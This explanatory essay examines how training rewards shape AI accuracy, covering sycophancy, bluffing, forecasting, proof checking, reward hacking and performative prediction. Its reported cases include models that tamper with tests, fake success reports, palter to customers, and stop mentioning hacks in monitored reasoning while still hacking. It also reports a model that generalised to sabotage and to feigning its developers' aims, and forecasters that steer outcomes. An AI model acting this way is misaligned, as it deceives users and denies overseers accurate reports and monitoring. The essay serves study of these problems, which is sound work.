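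*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how a moderate bias in raters can become a strong one in the trained model. An example with invented numbers shows the steps.

1. A user believes that the engraver was born in 1810, which is wrong. Before RLHF, the model agrees in 20% of its replies and corrects the user in the other 80%.
2. Raters who compare an agreeing reply with a correcting one choose the agreeing one 73% of the time.
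3. A reward model that fits these choices scores agreement one point higher.
4. If training reaches its optimum, it multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(gap/β), where the gap is that one point and β is the strength of the anchor to the original model. Agreement rises from 20% to 40% when β is 1, and to 65% when β is 0.5.

Training could not have amplified the model's agreement with the mistake if the model had never agreed with it. If raters had preferred corrections, the same mechanism would have made corrections more common.

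Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of many prompts in which a user was mistaken. Public reward models gave correction the higher average score on most prompts, but gave agreement the higher score on roughly 30–40%. Choosing the best-scoring reply from a larger set made agreement more common on the prompts where it had the higher average score and less common on the others.

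The proposed remedy is to deduct just enough reward for agreeing with a false belief to keep agreement at its original level. In the example, the deduction would be one point. But training then requires a reliable way to detect agreement and knowledge of which beliefs are false. A developer with that knowledge could often grade the answers for accuracy directly.

A model can also change its answer when the user hasn't suggested one. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" changed 4–11% of answers. The experiment couldn't test the cause, but the paper suggests that training on human feedback may have taught models to treat the question as a sign of error. If so, a person who questions an AI system to catch its mistakes may also cause it to change some correct answers.

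### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who asks a question also rates the replies, because a person with a mistaken belief will think a reply that agrees with it is correct. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons collect this kind of rating.

After OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, in April 2025, the model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Lambert cites a case in which it congratulated a user who claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

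OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' reactions. It completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later. User approval had influenced both the training and the decision to release, so the trial was unlikely to catch a fault that users enjoyed.

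OpenAI had changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. It promised to treat problems such as hallucination and deception as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

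### Bullshit and the "polite liar"

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" as a technical term for speech produced with indifference to truth. Liars have to pay attention to the truth to hide it. *Learning from AI's Bullshit* (Landes, 2025) contrasts liars with politicians who may not know what is true and just want to seem competent.

DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, argues that RLHF produces bullshit in this sense:

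1. RLHF rewards answers that satisfy raters.
2. Raters are satisfied by fluent, complete and confident answers, and mark down admissions of ignorance.
3. The reward is therefore indifferent to truth.
4. A system that learns from such a reward makes assertions to create an impression, whatever the evidence, and that is what Frankfurt meant by bullshit.

The second step has good support, at least for hedging. The third is too strong. DeVilling writes that under such a reward "truth carries no gradient", but that is true only where raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones at all, and raters do catch many errors. In the payoff table, even a rater who misses half of the wrong dates gives right dates one point more on average than wrong ones. In the programming experiment, raters' verdicts correlated with actual correctness at 0.49.

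One might also object that indifference is a state of mind. Frankfurt's bullshitter conceals an aim, whereas a language model may have no aims to conceal. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes two responses to this objection. Bergstrom and Ogbunu locate the intention in the model's designers. Hicks, Humphries and Slater distinguish "hard" bullshit, which requires an intention to mislead people about the speaker's aims, from "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference. DeVilling likewise describes "bullshit without bullshitter", a fault in how the statements are produced. Landes goes further and holds that everything a language model tells us is bullshit, whether right or wrong, because nothing in the model could care about the truth.

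Landes's version avoids the objection but has little to do with accuracy, since a thermometer doesn't care about the truth either and can still be accurate. For accuracy, it is more useful to ask whether a model's claims depend on the information it has, which researchers can measure without settling whether it has intentions.

Liang and colleagues propose such a measure, the Bullshit Index. They put a statement to the model as a multiple-choice question and record the probability it gives to the statement being true. They then check whether the model claims the same thing when talking to a user. The index is

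1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between the probabilities and the claims. It is 0 if the claims depend entirely on the model's information and 1 if they are unrelated to it. A model that always lied would also score 0, which fits Frankfurt's distinction.

They applied the index to shopping assistants. A customer wants a particular feature, such as 8K resolution on a television, but can see only the prices. The assistant's information about the feature is positive, negative or missing. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B claimed that the product had the feature, before and after training for customer satisfaction.

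| Assistant's information | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The index rose by about 0.29. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had mostly kept its information but become less committed to reporting it. Training also increased paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Its estimated harm to customers also nearly doubled. A grader that only checked whether each statement was true would miss paltering.

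The experiment was unusually favourable to bluffing because customer satisfaction was the only reward and the customers couldn't check what the assistant told them. The training also didn't use human raters. The models came from an earlier project, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), in which a larger language model played the customer. In a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, the same training raised each of four kinds of bullshit by only 8–10%, compared with 27–58% in the shop. The results show what approval can do to a model when it is the only reward, but commercial developers generally use other reward signals as well.

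### Rating answers with hindsight

The earlier project also proposed a remedy, which is to collect the rating after the customer has seen how the purchase turned out. An immediate rating depends on what the customer expects, and the assistant can raise those expectations by exaggerating. Making real people live with bad purchases would raise practical and ethical problems, so *RLHS*, short for Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, simulates the outcome:

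1. The simulated customer talks to the assistant and decides what to buy, if anything.
2. A language model with access to the product details works out what happens next, without relying on what the assistant said.
3. The customer learns, for example, that the television doesn't have 8K resolution.
4. Only then does the customer rate the assistant.

A false assurance no longer earns the assistant a good rating, though it can still persuade the customer to buy. Even an imperfect simulation removes the incentive to exaggerate, as long as its mistakes don't depend on the assistant's claims.

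Liang and colleagues then tested two trained assistants with 200 real people. In the table, the benefit is −1 for buying a product that lacks the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and above 0 for buying a suitable product, up to 1 for the cheapest suitable one.

| Assistant's training | Immediate rating (1–5) | Rating after the outcome (1–5) | Average benefit | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
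| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer either model. Some of the improvement also carried over to other subjects, although the training had covered only shopping. On a set of hallucination tests where higher is better, the original model averaged 0.44, the model trained on immediate feedback 0.43 and the hindsight model 0.50.

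Hindsight helps only if the outcome exposes the error. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no further information, so anyone the assistant had wrongly talked out of buying a good product would not have found out. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may miss consequences that unfold over many stages.

The simulator also needs the relevant facts, such as the shop's complete table of product features. A simulator with the parish register could expose every wrong birth date, but a developer with the register could use it as an answer key instead. If the simulator had only the model's own knowledge, it would confirm the model's best guess about three times in ten. That would discourage claims of certainty, but it wouldn't teach the model any new dates. If the model had high confidence in a wrong date, the simulator would probably confirm it.

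## When events, tests and proofs supply the grade

Developers can grade some answers without asking anyone's opinion. The next day's weather shows whether a forecast of rain was right, a proof checker accepts or rejects a proof, and a program passes or fails its tests. A model gains nothing here by sounding sure or agreeing with the user. But each grade covers only part of what people mean by a right answer, and training can improve that part without improving the rest.

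### Forecasts graded by events

Forecasting questions come with a free answer key, if the developer can wait for it. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a market where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. A contract's price is roughly the traders' estimate of the event's probability. Each question went through four steps:

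1. The researchers picked a random date while the question was still open.
2. They gave the model news headlines from before that date.
3. The model reasoned in writing and stated a probability, q.
4. Its reward was minus the Brier penalty, so an honest q had the best expected reward.

The Brier penalty can be the whole reward here without encouraging deliberate errors, because someone else chooses the event and the model only gives its probability.

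The researchers later mixed in 100,000 automatically generated questions. They tested the result on 1,265 Polymarket questions from after the training period, combining seven forecasts for each.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Model after training | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

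Always saying 50% would score 0.25. The trained model scored better than o1, a leading reasoning model of 2024 that was probably ten to a hundred times larger, but much worse than the market. In a simulation with one small bet per question, it still made a profit of $52, so its forecasts contained some information that the market prices lacked.

The best forecasts in the table came from people with money at risk, which could support the stakes argument. However, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the money, because a market price also pools what many traders know, while the model had a handful of headlines.

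In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) got a larger improvement from Qwen3-32B by training it on about 5,000 questions. On 293 questions that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus, the model's Brier score fell from 0.247, hardly better than always saying 50%, to 0.179, and its calibration error halved. A model from the same family with seven times as many parameters, but without this training, scored 0.211. The reward was the logarithmic score, which is safe when the model can't choose which event to forecast. Another language model determined the outcomes from later news. It could make mistakes, but it never saw the forecasts, so the forecaster couldn't learn to persuade it.

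### What a single outcome can teach

A forecast of 70% isn't wrong just because the event fails to happen. Suppose a type of event happens 70% of the time, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 80%. The overconfident forecaster gets the better Brier score whenever the event happens, which is on 70% of the questions. The forecaster who says 70% leads by only 0.01 per question on average, and it takes about 340 independent questions for that lead to reach twice its standard error.

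When events supply the grade, an update may strengthen poor reasoning because it happened to predict the result. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), rewarding a single outcome can teach a model to produce reasoning that merely rationalises that outcome. An answer key for an engraver's birth date doesn't have this noise, because the date is fixed and the key is either right or wrong.

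The group-relative update can also turn the noise into a bias. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening and the model makes two forecasts, 0% and 10%.

- If the event doesn't happen, the penalties are 0 and 0.01, and the 0% forecast does slightly better.
- If it happens, the penalties are 1 and 0.81, and the 0% forecast does much worse.

The honest forecast has a lower average penalty than the 0% forecast, 0.09 against 0.10. But dividing by the group's standard deviation turns both the small gap and the large one into advantages of +1 and −1. The 0% forecast then gets +1 nine times in ten, so training pushes the model towards false certainty. Without the division, the 0% forecast's rare large loss outweighs its frequent small gains.

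Turtel and colleagues found this in 2025. With the division, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many of them at exactly 0 or 1, compared with 7.9% without it. The model that used the division gave a probability of zero to Donald Trump saying "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press appearance, although it had reasoned only that this was extremely unlikely.

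Removing the division did not stop some answers from switching between Chinese and English or breaking off mid-sentence. A reward computed from the final number did little to discourage this, so the researchers added penalties for gibberish and for a missing explanation, a modest form of process feedback.

Longer training can make forecasts extreme again. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) treats forecasts near 0% or 100% as a likely sign that the model is no longer searching and reasoning properly, and recommends remedies such as stopping training early.

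### Keeping later information out

Waiting for events is slow, so most of this training uses questions whose outcomes are already known. The developer then has to make sure the model hasn't learned those outcomes. Otherwise, training rewards the model for recalling them, which doesn't help it predict future events.

Outcomes can leak through pretraining text that describes the event, or through a search tool that returns an article with the wrong date. The choice of questions can also reveal the answer. If a collection of questions settled by 2025 includes "Will the minister resign before 2030?", the answer is almost certainly yes, because a no would still be pending. For their test, Turtel and colleagues kept only questions that had been due to close by the time they built the collection, and used another model to flag headlines that revealed too much. They also showed each training question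 only once, in date order, because a second pass let the model memorize the outcomes.

Telling a model to ignore what it knows is a poor substitute for using a model that doesn't know it. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites work by Lopez-Lira and colleagues in which models told to forget later events did not behave like models that never knew about them.

The alternative is to train on questions that are still open. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system in which a model searches for evidence, makes forecasts, and receives a Brier-based reward once the outcomes are known. Its forecasts on a fixed set of 500 questions improved over eight consecutive days of training. Training on open questions removes the usual sources of leakage, but it favours questions that settle within days, because a forecast can't be used for training until its outcome is known.

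### Comparisons with human forecasters

Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) found that they still led every model on ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events. By July 2026, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, and Cassi's ranked above them on questions taken from prediction sites.

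However, the superforecasters had made their forecasts in 2024, and the models answered mostly different questions. The institute adjusts for difficulty, but Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* objects that the adjusted comparison is an extrapolation, not a head-to-head contest. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute lists the same limitation.

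A more awkward problem is that questions from prediction sites showed everyone a recent market price or crowd forecast, which was already a strong forecast. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that 442 of 527 forecasters did significantly worse than if they had repeated that number. None demonstrably beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. On an index where always saying 50% scores 50 points, the benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while copying the price would have scored 70.9.

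Direct contests between humans and AIs are also close. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026) reports that humans took the first two places in the latest completed Metaculus Cup and an AI took third. The contest had only about fifty questions, so luck could easily have changed that order.

These results show how well AI systems can forecast, but they don't isolate the effect of outcome feedback. Cassi's system, for example, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. The before-and-after comparisons are better evidence that training on events helps.

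### What a checked proof guarantees

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs. In Lean, a widely used one, a person or a model writes both the theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small core program, the kernel, then checks that every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier theorems. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which helped reach silver-medal standard on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, learned from rewards based on such checks.

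Lean's kernel checks the reasoning itself, so eloquence and lucky guesses don't help, and the grade is close to perfect for the theorem as stated. The remaining risks are a bug in the kernel and a careless set-up. Lean lets users write "sorry" in place of a missing proof or add their own axioms, so the grader has to reject both. Otherwise a model could earn the reward by assuming what it was supposed to prove.

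The kernel can't check whether the formal theorem is the intended one. Twin primes are pairs such as 11 and 13, and the twin prime conjecture holds that there are infinitely many. Written formally, it becomes "for every number N there is a larger number p such that p is prime and p + 2 is prime". If the translator writes "or" instead of "and", the statement follows at once from Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. Lean would correctly accept a short proof of it, but the proof would establish nothing new about twin primes.

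Formal conventions cause subtler errors. In Lean's natural numbers, 3 − 5 is 0, so "if a − b = 0, then a = b" is false, although it is true in ordinary arithmetic. A translator can also write assumptions that contradict each other, and then any conclusion can be proved from them.

A model given a fixed statement to prove has a sound incentive, since only a valid proof earns a reward. If the same model also translates the problem and its reward depends only on the proof, training favours translations that are easy to prove. For the 2024 Olympiad, people translated the problems by hand. A bad translation does less harm in training, because proving the wrong theorem is still practice.

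Someone still has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, but these are usually far shorter than the proof, so the checker replaces a long, difficult judgement with a smaller one. It is of little use to a genealogist, because a proof could show that a birth date follows from the entries in a parish register, but not that the clerk wrote the entries correctly.

### Passing the tests

Most software comes without a proof. The usual grade is a test suite, which covers only the inputs that somebody thought to include.

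Suppose a model has to write a program that calculates people's age at death. Subtracting the year of birth from the year of death gives the right age only for those who had already had their birthday that year, or about half. A program that does this has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten randomly chosen tests. A fault that affects one input in a hundred is much harder to catch, and twenty random tests would miss it 82% of the time.

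More tests help against honest mistakes, but they help much less if the model can read them or interfere with them, since it can then store the expected answers or change how the results are recorded. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute studied this in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* by leaving three loopholes in a set of programming tasks. A model could return an object that counts as equal to everything, end the program with a success code before the tests ran, or rewrite the test report.

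In one version of the experiment, the researchers described these tricks in the prompt and told the model not to use them. All four models still learned to use them under most training settings. The tasks were hard, and the researchers had removed those that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve in one try. When a model can't solve a task honestly, training can reinforce only successful cheating.

Evaluators can measure cheating with tasks that have no honest solution, because any pass must then come from a trick. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, gives these rates:

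| Impossible task | Model | No instruction | Told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Programming | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer's screen | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Using a computer's screen | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |

The newer model cheated less and responded better to the instruction, so the older one was slightly worse on the screen tasks. In December 2026, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

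Ordinary performance figures may not reveal the problem. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, researchers trained models in four games with built-in loopholes. The models learned shortcuts such as overstating how many of their answers were correct or altering a score field they could reach. In some cases, their normal task scores held steady or rose as the shortcuts spread. *Why do models task game* found that DeepSeek v4 Pro's cheating depended partly on its beliefs about oversight and the grader, though motives may differ between models.

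### Does cheating spread to other behaviour?

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether a model that learns to fake a test result learns only that trick or becomes less trustworthy in general.

Anthropic researchers gave a model information about reward hacking and trained it on programming tasks from their production systems. It learned to hack its rewards, and then cooperated with malicious actors, attempted sabotage and pretended to share its developers' aims.

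Golechha and colleagues tried to reproduce this with open models and got mixed results. Some models trained on synthetic documents about reward hacking misbehaved more after learning to cheat, but their average rate across the misconduct tests was only about 6–13%. Most of that misconduct came from one test, which measures whether a model will frame a colleague. Two runs of the same small model had rates of 65% and 39% on that test. In two of the four models, training on the documents had already increased misconduct before any reinforcement learning, so learning to cheat can't fully explain the increase.

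A third result comes from the cheating versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 in the reward-seeking experiments. These models found many loopholes without being told about them, yet apart from cheating they showed almost no misconduct. Perhaps a model that has read about "reward hacking" as a type of bad behaviour comes to treat itself as a bad character, while a model that discovers tricks by chance learns only the tricks. But the experiments also differed in their models and tasks, so this remains a guess.

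The narrower effect still matters for accuracy, because when a program passes by tampering with its tests, the user receives a false report that the work is done.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct even though the method is invalid. Outcome feedback rewards this as much as proper division. The method also works for 19/95, but it turns 12/24 into 1/4 instead of 1/2, so it would score lower than sound arithmetic on a varied set of fractions. Outcome feedback can therefore correct bad reasoning if the training questions include enough cases where it fails, while process feedback, which grades the steps, can catch the mistake the first time.

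In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind compared feedback on reasoning steps with feedback on final answers alone, using primary-school word problems. Both led to similar shares of wrong final answers, and labels for final answers were much cheaper to collect. To get the reasoning right as well, the researchers needed labels for individual steps or a reward model that imitated such labels. Among solutions with the right final answer, their best system reduced the share with faulty reasoning from the previous best of 14.0% to 3.4%.

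In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI used harder competition problems and about 800,000 human labels for individual solution steps. They had reward models choose the best of 1,860 solutions to each test problem. The reward model trained on step labels chose a solution with the right answer 78.2% of the time, against 72.4% for the one trained on final answers. Here process feedback improved the answers too. One likely reason is that harder problems have longer solutions, which makes it more useful to know which step went wrong. But the experiment tested how well the reward models chose among finished solutions, and didn't use them to train the model that wrote the solutions.

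Later work has not settled on either method. While developing R1, DeepSeek tried grading individual steps but gave it up because steps were hard to define and to judge automatically. Rewarding final answers worked well without step grades, but a proof in ordinary language has no final number to check. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), the company trained one model to look for flaws in whole proofs and used another check to confirm that the reported flaws were real. The resulting system reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 Olympiad problems. Such a grader can handle proofs that nobody has translated into Lean, but it can also make mistakes, and a flawed proof might earn a high grade by being persuasive.

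Process feedback may help most in forecasting, because a single event is weak evidence about the reasoning behind a forecast. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* reports that step-by-step rewards have improved some numerical forecasting models. A human forecaster could likewise earn credit for checking how often similar events have happened, regardless of the outcome.

### An accidental penalty on written reasoning

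Process feedback grades a model's written reasoning, which may not match what determines its answer. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well as its solutions.

According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the run, while features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning might have mistakenly concluded that the penalty was working.

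If those features track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while disclosed hacks would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often throughout. That comparison is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention hacks less often, though it comes from one small run. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had deliberately produced a similar effect by penalising a model for writing about its intention to cheat.

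In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) use the accident to illustrate why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. A grader can still safely reward valid steps in a mathematical proof, because a step is valid or invalid whatever led the model to write it. But a remark such as "I'll just copy the expected output" is useful only as evidence of what the model is doing, and penalising it could train the model to leave out the remark and still copy the output.

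Leaving a model's reasoning ungraded may not be enough to keep it honest. Golechha and colleagues never penalised their models for mentioning hacks, but when they used a stronger penalty for departing from the original model, one model learned to hack while writing as though it were solving the problem properly. This may have happened because the penalty discourages text the original model would be unlikely to write, and the original model would normally have described an honest attempt.

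## Predictions that influence their own outcome

No answer about an engraver's birthday can change the day he was born. But a forecast can change the event it describes if people read it beforehand. Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI system's estimate of the chance that a bank will fail, and depositors withdraw their money when the estimate is high. If the published chance is q, the true chance becomes

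0.1 + 0.8q

| Published forecast | True chance of failure | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 20% | 26% | 0.196 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 80% | 74% | 0.196 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

Only the 50% forecast matches the chance it brings about, but it has the worst expected score. The expected penalty has two parts, one for the gap between the forecast and the true chance and one for the event's unpredictability. The forecast here affects both, unlike the confidence stated for a birth date. Moving from 50% to either extreme adds 0.01 to the first part but cuts the second from 0.25 to 0.09.

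The penalty is the same at 0% and 100%, so it gives the forecaster no reason to prefer a bank that probably survives to one that probably fails. A human analyst paid by the same formula would face the same temptation, and higher pay would strengthen it.

### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

Researchers call this situation performative prediction, after a 2020 paper. *Performative Prediction* distinguishes two possible goals for a forecaster. A forecast is performatively stable if it is the best one for the outcomes it brings about, as 50% is for the bank. It is performatively optimal if it has the best expected score after accounting for its effect on the outcome, as 0% and 100% do.

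The sociologist Robert Merton popularised the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a belief that starts out false and becomes true because people act on it. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses "self-fulfilling" for any forecast that matches the event's probability after the forecast has influenced it. The paper treats such forecasts as the honest ones because a reader can rely on the stated probability.

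Sometimes a forecaster can't give an honest forecast, because people's response to any forecast would make it wrong. Suppose officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50%, and distancing always works. A forecast above 50% then prevents the outbreak, which happens after any other forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) points out that a forecaster can avoid this problem by making two forecasts, one with distancing and one without.

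A self-defeating forecast can also be what people need. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that when we ask about future risks, we want predictions that prevent the outcomes they describe.

### How far the best-scoring forecast strays

Oesterheld and colleagues assume that the forecaster knows how its forecast will affect the event and chooses the forecast with the best expected score. They prove that, for a broad range of smooth influences, that forecast is almost never honest.

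The distortion can be subtle. If the bank's true chance of failure were 0.24 + 0.2q, where q is the forecast, the honest forecast would be 30%. But the forecaster would score slightly better by saying 23%, which makes the true chance about 29%.

For two outcomes and the Brier penalty, their bound on the error is

|forecast − true chance| ≤ influence × |forecast − 0.5|

where the influence is the most that the true chance moves for each point of change in the forecast. In the second example this gives 0.2 × 0.27, or about 5 points, which is the actual error. In the first example the bound is 40 points, but the error is only 10 because a forecast can't go below 0% or above 100%. If the influence were 0.01, the error could be at most half a point. The problem is therefore negligible for forecasts that hardly anyone acts on.

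When there are only two outcomes, a developer can make the error as small as they like by using a different scoring rule. But the penalty for a given mistake then has to vary enormously across the range of probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to offering a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half. An AI system trained that way might learn very little about events with even odds.

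With three or more outcomes, such as a bank that fails, survives or merges with a rival, no proper scoring rule can remove the error, which is the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities. When the forecast's influence is small, the smallest error that any rule can guarantee still grows at least in proportion to that influence. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the error averaged 0.10, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences.

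Honesty also doesn't determine which outcome a forecast brings about. In another of their examples, the three honest forecasts of the chance of a bank run are 10%, 60% and 90%, but depositors would much prefer the 10% forecast.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

In this literature, an oracle is an AI system that does nothing but answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a "counterfactual oracle", which earns rewards only for answers that nobody reads:

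1. The oracle gives its answer.
2. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone. An automatic grader waits for the event and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule.
3. The rest of the time, the oracle gets a reward of zero whatever it said, and people then read the answer.

The oracle is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer, so it can't increase its reward by influencing readers. If the bank has a 20% chance of failing when no forecast is published, the oracle's best answer is 20%. But publishing that forecast raises the chance to 26%, so it is accurate only if nobody sees it.

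Armstrong and O'Rourke found the same gap when they trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became the sum of 70% of what it would otherwise have been and 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if people read a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on the ones people read.

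For a warning, the useful prediction may be the one that assumes nobody reads it, since officials want to know how bad an outbreak will be if they do nothing. A depositor deciding whether to withdraw money needs a prediction that accounts for how people will react to reading it.

The method also requires people to act sometimes without seeing the oracle's answer. To learn whether a medical treatment works, someone has to give the treatment when nobody has read the answer. People also can't hide the first oracle's answer and then ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might then predict an outcome influenced by the second's answer.

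### Making forecasters compete

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) proposed scoring each forecaster by how much it beats its rivals. Suppose two systems publish forecasts for the bank, and depositors respond to the average. If both forecast 100%, their expected penalties are equal and neither gains. If one switches to 50%, the average becomes 75% and the true chance becomes 70%. The expected penalties are then 0.25 for the 50% forecast and 0.30 for the 100% forecast. In this example, 50% is the best choice whatever the rival forecasts. A forecaster no longer gains by making the event more predictable, because that helps both forecasters equally.

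Hudson's main theorem concerns forecasts that guide a decision. Suppose a regulator wants to choose the better of two plans to rescue a bank. Plan A has a 50% chance of saving the bank, and plan B has a 25% chance. If the regulator asks for a separate forecast for each plan, the regulator's choice no longer affects the chances being forecast, but the forecaster has a new opportunity to mislead.

- A single forecaster who reports both chances honestly gets plan A chosen, with an expected penalty of 0.25.
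- If the forecaster claims that plan A has only a 20% chance, the regulator picks plan B. The expected penalty falls to 0.19, and nobody ever finds out that the claim about plan A was false.
- Now add an honest rival, and let the regulator believe the more favourable forecast for each plan. The regulator picks plan A, and the false claim has an expected penalty of 0.34 against the rival's 0.25.

Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule for a single forecaster avoids this problem in general. Hudson proves that competition between forecasters avoids it, and that among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules can do so. The proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true chances, but two copies of the same model might share a mistake, and the score would not reveal it to either.

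Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight possible actions and eight outcomes. Training deliberately accounted for how predictions affected decisions. Models trained without competition became more accurate about the actions people chose but less accurate across all actions, and the benefit to users leveled off early. Competition prevented this and also reduced steering in models that had already learned to steer. The simulation supports the theory but involved no real events.

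Boeken and colleagues suggest another remedy, estimating the event's unpredictability and subtracting it from the penalty. A 100% forecast for the bank would then lose 0.01 on average, and the honest 50% forecast would lose nothing. But the estimate needs at least two outcomes under the same forecast, and a bank usually fails only once, so a developer would need several similar banks with the same published forecast.

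### Training on past events only

Most of the training on resolved questions described earlier avoids this problem because the forecast comes too late to affect the event. Hudson cut the link between predictions and decisions in this way, and models that had learned to steer outcomes did so less. Competition between two differing predictions worked faster and better.

It is less clear what such a model will do once people start reading its forecasts. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which examines whether developers could use powerful AI systems safely as pure predictors, points out that historical data contain no case where the model's forecast changed the outcome. Training therefore gives the model no reason either to consider its influence or to ignore it.

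Suppose the model does ignore its influence and forecasts a 20% chance that the bank will fail. The developer sees that banks with this forecast fail 26% of the time and retrains the model on the new results. The forecast rises to 26%, which raises the true chance to 31%. After ten rounds, the forecast is about 47%, and it settles at 50%. Each round improves the forecasts' calibration but also makes the bank more likely to fail.

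*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of algorithms that learn continuously from new data converges on stable forecasts. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), stable forecasts are easier to find and certify than optimal ones. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that a stable forecast can have the worst score available, as it does for the bank. Good calibration on events that a model has influenced is therefore weak evidence that publishing its forecasts did any good.

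### Steering without a plan

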